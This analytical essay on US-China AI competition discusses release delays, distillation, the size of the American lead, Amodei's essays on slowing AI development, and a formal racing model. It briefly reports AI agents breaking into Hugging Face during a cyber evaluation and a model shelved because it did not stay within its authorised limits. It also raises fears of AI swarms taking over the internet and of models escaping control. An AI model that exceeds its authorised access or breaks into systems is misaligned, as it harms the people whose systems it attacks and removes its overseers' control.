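Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how little one company can withhold alone. The company's staff had the model from 24 February, and the public got the comparable Claude Fable 5 three and a half months later, on 9 June. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and that model scored less than one ECI point below Fable 5 in Epoch AI's September data. Followers therefore had a public model of roughly the same general capability two months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

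Anthropic's delay did more to limit access to attack skills. On ExploitBench, which tests browser attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 16 percentage points below Mythos Preview.

A government can make all developers delay their releases. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the White House set up what amounted to an involuntary approval system for frontier models because it feared what Mythos could do in cyberattacks. If such a system treated all the leading developers alike, it could come much closer to ChinaTalk's example than a voluntary delay by Anthropic would.

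### What can leak from an unreleased model

Withholding a model is a stronger defence against distillation than anything a company can do once the model is on sale, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

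But a spy can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and staff can carry its methods to other companies. Even announcing the model helps competitors. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results in April, so competitors knew what was possible two months before most customers could try it. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. To keep competitors from learning what is possible, a company would have to say nothing about its best model, which would make it hard to warn anyone about its dangers.

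### The commercial cost

Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report. Amodei wrote in October that the wait until June probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was listing decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially, and its researchers had Mythos the whole time. The delay therefore mainly sacrificed Anthropic's public lead and the customers who pay for it, which makes his remark weaker evidence against ChinaTalk than it appears.

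Lost sales could eventually shrink the internal lead too, since revenue pays for chips and researchers. Customers also show a developer where a model fails in real work, and a small group of partners can't replace all of that feedback. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Government-imposed delays carry a similar risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

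Delaying a release by a few months probably has little effect on research at a company as rich as Anthropic. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Its revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. That was slow for Anthropic, but the slowdown came after it had released Fable 5, so the Mythos delay is not the obvious cause. thezvi points instead to unpopular Claude models, problems with how Fable retains customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A smaller developer that needs each new model to raise money would find waiting much harder.

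ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose revenue from a delay but doubts that Chinese developers would necessarily collect it. A customer who wants the best model available might stay with an older American one. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. If a delay cut the public lag to three or four months, more companies would have reason to switch.

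### Can Chinese developers learn from each other instead?

Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so a company cut off from new American models could build on another Chinese company's work. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to people the author spoke to, DeepSeek releases a base model not far from the frontier, and other companies close the remaining gap through post-training once they can get the right inputs.

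Know-how seems to have spread widely among Chinese companies. Forkast lists developers' own results on DeepSWE 1.1, a coding test that is relatively hard to prepare for. Kimi K3 scored 67.5, Z.ai's small GLM-5.3-Flash 63.4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 56.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash 54.4. The companies used different test setups, and Forkast advises treating the scores only as a rough guide.

Sharing models can bring weaker Chinese developers up to the level of the best one, but it gives the best one nothing stronger to copy. Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek V4 was probably the best open model available at the time but still could not compete with frontier American models. The "right inputs" for post-training presumably include the outputs of American models, which a release delay would withhold. Sharing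 among Chinese developers would therefore reduce the effect of a delay but not eliminate it.

### What a release delay does for safety

A delay mainly reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse a model. Anthropic used the months before June to strengthen its cyber safeguards, while a small group of partners used Mythos for defence. A delay also postpones any copying of the model. According to the Russian report, Amodei does not see distillation as a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, and worries more that a copy would have the model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

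While a developer delays a release, capability keeps growing inside the company. A delay therefore doesn't provide what Amodei (2026) calls for in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. It also doesn't protect against a model escaping its developer's control during testing, or against the theft of its weights. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and a longer wait before release would not have stopped them.

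Delaying releases may also leave outsiders less prepared. A security researcher who studies frontier models to see which threats are coming told Axios that limits on access to American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate those threats.

Developers can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. A strict rule of this kind would address a danger that release delays do not, but the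 leader could no longer extend its internal lead without slowing its own training.

### Withheld models and Chinese releases in 2026

American developers withheld, restricted or cancelled several models in 2026. The table lists these decisions and the releases that followed, alongside the main Chinese models of the same period.

| Date in 2026 | American models | Chinese-developed models |
|---|---|---|
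| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview | Kimi K2.5, from January, is the best available |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | Kimi K2.6 follows on 20 April, and DeepSeek V4 comes out in spring |
| June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 on 9 June, then suspends it | GLM-5.2 |
| 16 July | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are on sale | Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are still unreleased | GLM-5.3 |
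| Early September | Fable 5.1 on the 1st, and GPT-6 Astra starts its rollout on the 3rd | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remain the main rivals |
| Late September and October | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 23 October |
| November | Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 | GLM-5.4, in place of the delayed GLM-5.5 |

In April, the internal lead was clearly larger than the public one. Kimi K2.6 was six ECI points behind the best public American model when Moonshot released it. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, had about 161 points, which put K2.6 more than nine points behind it.

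The suspension of Fable 5 was too short to show much about whether delaying releases extends a lead. Later in June, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, says the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models at the end of the month. If these were the same two models, the suspension lasted three weeks at most. GLM-5.2 also came out in June, too soon for the suspension to have affected its training.

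### Did withheld models explain Kimi K3's catch-up?

scaling01 thinks that they mostly did. In this account, OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 by July but were holding them back because the legal position was uncertain. Had they released them, nobody would have said that China was catching up. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, made a similar argument in August. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* quotes his view that the gap between public and internal models was widening, which made it harder for open models to catch up.

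Holding models back made K3 look closer to the top of the rankings than it was, but it explains very little of K3's lag in months. K3 trailed the best public American model by about five ECI points in July, and by almost ten once GPT-6 Astra arrived in September with 167 points. But the backward-looking lag hardly depends on models withheld in July, because the frontier had already passed K3's level in March, with GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, makes the lag 4.7 months instead of 4.4.

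It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was ready in July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August for models it was preparing to deploy, so part of Astra's training may have come after K3's launch. In that case, some of the September jump was new progress.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra had little effect on the US lead over China because the company's American rivals kept releasing models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November (thezvi, *AI #196*). Between the cancellation and that release, Willison (2026) tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese model did not catch up with the public frontier, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

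### The cyber evidence

American developers restricted cyber capabilities more than any other capabilities in 2026, so if delay worked, it should have slowed Chinese progress most in that area. The opposite seems to have happened. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August. By then, Fable 5 had been on general sale for only nine weeks, with safeguards intended to block attacks. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run takes about three months, so Z.ai probably didn't get most of this ability by copying the attacks of Mythos-class models.

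GLM-5.3 could have picked up some of its skill at building exploits indirectly. ChinaTalk describes building exploits as coding aimed at someone else's systems, and American models had been producing good code for anyone who paid. Withholding one dangerous skill may therefore achieve little if followers can still learn a closely related one. GLM-5.3 is also only one model, and its strength is narrow. As of 1 December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos to arrive within months.

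### What would separate the causes

The 2026 record can't show how much release delays alone slowed Chinese developers. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was unusually capable, so the delay coincided with a jump that would have widened the lead anyway. Followers also need months to train on new material, so a delay in spring might not affect their releases until autumn. By then, stronger defences against distillation were in place, and new limits on rented chips followed in November. Any of these measures, or ordinary trouble in training, could make a Chinese model late.

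A better test would start with the dates when developers finished their models and the models' scores at the time. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check even the training delay Anthropic announced in November, because both the old date and the new one come from Anthropic. Independent evaluators inside the companies could confirm such dates, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

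OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and has asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Such data from several developers could reveal progress that isn't visible from their releases, but OpenAI's data covers only pretraining and would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

Researchers would also need to know what Chinese models learned from American ones. mtslive suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on the capabilities of public American models. With that measurement for each field, researchers could compare Chinese progress in the skills American developers withheld with progress in those they released. Chip limits should affect both sets of skills, so a slowdown only in the withheld skills would suggest that the release delay caused it.

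ByteDance could provide another comparison if it follows its ban on distilling other companies' models. A release delay should then slow ByteDance less than it slows Moonshot or Z.ai. But ByteDance probably has a large stockpile of Nvidia chips, so researchers would have to account for that before attributing the difference to the delay.

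## How much of a lead could be spent on slowing down?

American developers could probably slow down by about half a year before Chinese developers caught up, or by somewhat more if the slowdown also held Chinese developers back. People who favour a slowdown usually want longer than that, and Dario Amodei hopes for a year or two. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or from an agreement with China.

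### Amodei's September essay

Treating the lead as a budget means counting it as time that a country can give up without losing first place. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argued that every month of lead would matter for safety because both sides in a tight race would drop their caution. Amodei made a similar case to ChinaTalk in early 2025, saying he wanted the United States to widen its lead first and spend part of it later.

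By September 2026 Amodei thought it was time to use the lead to slow down. AI was speeding up its own development, which could soon outpace developers' ability to control their models. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believed extra time would be useful now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

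His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
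3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei argues that in the second step, democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without being overtaken by Chinese projects that have not slowed down. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his main measures as refusing China advanced chips, cracking down on chip smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him predicting that such measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

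### A year or two against half a year

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The table compares that extra time with several estimates of the lead, including one from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. He put the lead at six to nine months in July and thought it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

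| Estimate of the lead | Months | Share of one extra year | Share of two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from public releases | 6.5 | 54% | 27% |
| With ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models | 8.5 | 71% | 35% |
| Chhabra, July 2026 | 6 to 9 | 50–75% | 25–38% |
| Chhabra, had there been no distillation | 12 to 18 | 100–150% | 50–75% |

By any of the estimates, the present lead is too short to allow even a one-year slowdown. Using all of it would also leave the two countries level, which Amodei wants to avoid. He claims that a coordinated strategy could provide the time without sacrificing the American lead. That can be true only if China slows down about as much as the United States does, either by agreement or because American controls force it to.

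Many safety measures would use up far less than a year of the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that means losing 2 per cent of American computing power, the delay would be about three days at the 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute that IFP's figures imply. Embedded evaluators would probably cause little delay too. The size of the lead becomes a constraint only when a policy holds back training itself.

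### Which lag is the right budget?

The backward-looking lag is the figure that people usually quote, but Amodei's limit concerns the future. He doesn't want Chinese developers to reach critical capabilities first. The delay that American developers can afford is therefore the difference between two arrival dates:

affordable delay = date the follower reaches the critical level − date the leader would reach it without slowing down

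In the earlier example, the leader has 160 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gains 14 a year, while the follower has 152. If the critical level is 174 points, the leader would reach it in a year.

| Follower's pace | Follower reaches 160 (forward-looking lag) | Follower reaches 174 | Delay the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | in 9.6 months | in 26.4 months | 14.4 months |
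| 14 points a year | in 6.9 months | in 18.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 17 points a year | in 5.6 months | in 15.5 months | 3.5 months |

The backward-looking lag is 6.9 months in every case, so it is the right budget only if the follower improves at the leader's old pace. The forward-looking lag is a closer estimate, and it is exactly right if the critical level lies just above the present frontier. If that level is further away, any difference in speed has more time to add up. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American models improved more slowly, so the budget is likely to be somewhat larger than the measured lag. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody knows how far away the critical level is.

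Uncertainty in the scores, however, is a reason to slow down less. Kimi K3's lag at its release, for example, could have been anywhere from three to seven months. A government determined to stay ahead would have to plan on a lead of about three months. It might also find out late that it had slowed down too much, because the public learns how good a Chinese model is only when its developer releases it.

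### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had set a target for the lead in *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so China could not match an American breakthrough of that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models stay a few months behind, spread around the world because they are cheap, and strengthen the Chinese military's hackers.

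Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and because governments hesitate to regulate. It also believes that talks with China on safety go best when the United States is far ahead. On Chinese safety practices, it cites a count from last year in which only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations, and a CAISI test of responses to plainly malicious requests. Under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

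A lead of 12 to 24 months would match the "year or two" that Amodei later asked for, but only the lower end looks reachable on present figures. Anthropic cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if it tightens its restrictions. By the compute formula, that ratio gives a lead of 11 months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 18 months if it grows fivefold. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 169 at 13-fold growth. But Anthropic expects the gap in compute to widen, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

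ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to Anthropic's whole approach. Its author, who grew up in an evangelical church, writes that the company's policy papers show signs of religious dogma, including an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence.

### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic has also made its willingness to pause depend on having a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

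The argument for the change is that if one company stops alone, less careful companies take over the frontier. But Anthropic would rarely meet the new condition. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when Anthropic expects safety to suffer most.

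### What the November essay changed

In his sequel, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wanted export controls. The main change was that he now asked for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would cover only frontier developers and require them to assess a model's risks when they start training it, start using it internally, and release it. Regulators could block any of those steps. Amodei also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres.

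Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Once a model passed a threshold, regulators could stop its training or release unless safety had improved to match. He doesn't propose specific thresholds and would let a qualified agency such as CAISI set them.

Under such a law, the length of a slowdown would depend on how fast safety research progressed. If researchers needed a year to meet the standard, developers would have to wait a year, even if their lead was only six months. Amodei's two essays are therefore compatible only if researchers can meet the standard before the lead runs out, or if the regulator can approve a model that hasn't met it in order to protect the lead.

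He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and this would use up some of the lead too. If the new model would have made research 20 per cent faster, a 90-day wait would lose them 18 days of progress at the old pace. If it would have doubled the speed of research, they would lose 90 days. The loss would recur with each major model and grow as AI took over more of the work.

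Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and related work, and begun moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but is continuing small-scale research.

Amodei called those six weeks "very substantial", given that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But the six weeks mostly reduce Anthropic's own lead over other American companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker points out, so the American lead over China hardly depends on when Anthropic starts one training run.

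Critics criticized the essay from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company's racing to stay in front leads others to race too.

### The racing model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

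A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its best possible victory is then worth just under *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can safely go up to that point:

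leader's safety level = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety. It can spend twice its lead if enmity is half as strong, because the follower would rather see a careful rival win than take a large risk of disaster. Measures that widen the lead could fail to increase safety if they also make the follower more hostile. If chip controls raised the lead Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised enmity *e* from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

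The three researchers also concluded that information can increase the danger. Their model gives the following average chances of disaster for two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are the safest, because they can't tell when the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to decide it. Real developers test their own models, so the relevant comparison is between knowing only their own capability and knowing both. Learning the rival's capability raises the danger from 33 to 42 per cent in one case, but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent when enmity is weaker. Regularly publishing the lead could therefore do harm if it showed two hostile rivals that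 they were nearly level, but do good if it corrected a mistaken belief that they were.

The percentages don't apply to the United States and China. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, the race has a single finish line, and followers learn nothing from the leader. Some safety work also improves products, so it slows teams less than it does in the model.

### Trump and Bessent

President Trump rejects slowing down. "We're leading China in AI," he said on 14 September, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also described the calls for government action as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also considers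 it critical to stay ahead of China. Amodei cites Bessent with approval on the danger of a Chinese lead, so they disagree more about whether the United States has time to slow down than about China.

Any delay carries some risk of losing if the first country to build very powerful AI wins everything and nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. But hurrying is also risky, because the winner could lose control of its own AI. In the racing model, a leader that knows the size of its lead gains nothing by refusing to spend it on safety, because it would have won anyway.

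The Trump administration has also been less strict about protecting the lead than Amodei would like. NDTV notes that Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation. Trump has to consider China's control of rare earths, the metals American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Making the lead as large as possible could therefore do the United States considerable harm outside AI.

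### Does the best model decide national power?

Some critics doubt that a few months' lead in models matters as much as Trump and Amodei assume. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what it would be leading in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Military drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems could not detect the attack or recover from it.

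*Diffuse and Democratize* argues that spreading AI through supply chains, cloud contracts and public institutions is as strategically important as frontier breakthroughs. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* questions the premise that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that China will reach advanced AI within a handful of years whatever the United States does, and therefore argues for working on rules that would apply to everyone.

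If these critics are right, the United States could give up more of its lead by slowing down than Amodei allows, because falling behind for a few months would do less harm. Their argument is weakest in cybersecurity, where a new model can be useful almost immediately. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

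A very large lead might also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. An overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window".

### The reaction in China

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk that developers lose control of AI.

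Chinese experts who spoke to Global Times made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while restricting its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain political importance and higher valuations when they describe their technology as decisive for national security.

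Amodei could answer Xiang that chip controls would make everyone safer by giving democracies time to slow down. But Beijing would hardly see that slowdown as a concession, because it would depend on delaying China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to frontier compute.

The Chinese government also worries about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's, warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was mostly concerned about what foreigners might do with AI, whereas Amodei also fears AI that nobody controls.

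### Would any lead feel large enough?

Qian, who suspects that Washington would always want a bigger lead, argues that people who fear China's progress can always find another advantage to worry about. Qian considers several of these supposed advantages and finds that none would matter much during a slowdown:

- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
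- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so developers in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. David Sacks's record fits this worry, since he objected to heavy regulation just as firmly after his estimate of the lead had grown. Politicians could make it harder to keep changing the required lead by stating in advance how large it must be and how they would measure it. Amodei has not said how large a lead would be enough either, and "as large as possible" doesn't specify when a slowdown could start.

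### Agreement with China

A mutual slowdown would not use up the lead. If both sides in the earlier example halved their pace, the leader would need two years to reach 174 points instead of one, and the score gap would stay at eight points. That would provide the extra year that the measured lead is too short to provide. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement by employees of frontier developers based on the same reasoning, that no single company or country can slow down alone. Most people who want a full pause also want it to be mutual, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for an enforceable treaty that China would sign.

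The two governments are far from such a treaty. Before their talks in September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. It did not expect the talks to produce a treaty. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that China would like the United States to remove export controls and other "containment measures" in return for cooperation. Amodei relies on those measures to widen the lead, so Washington might have to choose between a longer lead and a better chance of an agreement.

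After Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his sequel. The channel could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either side trains. An agreement to limit training speed would need a way for each country to check the other's data centres. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) adds that other countries could have little say if the two powers set the pace between them.

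The United States could start slowing down before it reached an agreement with China. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate on its own because following American work matters so much to Chinese developers. A six-month lead could allow a moderate slowdown while the two governments negotiated, but probably not for the whole negotiation if it took years.
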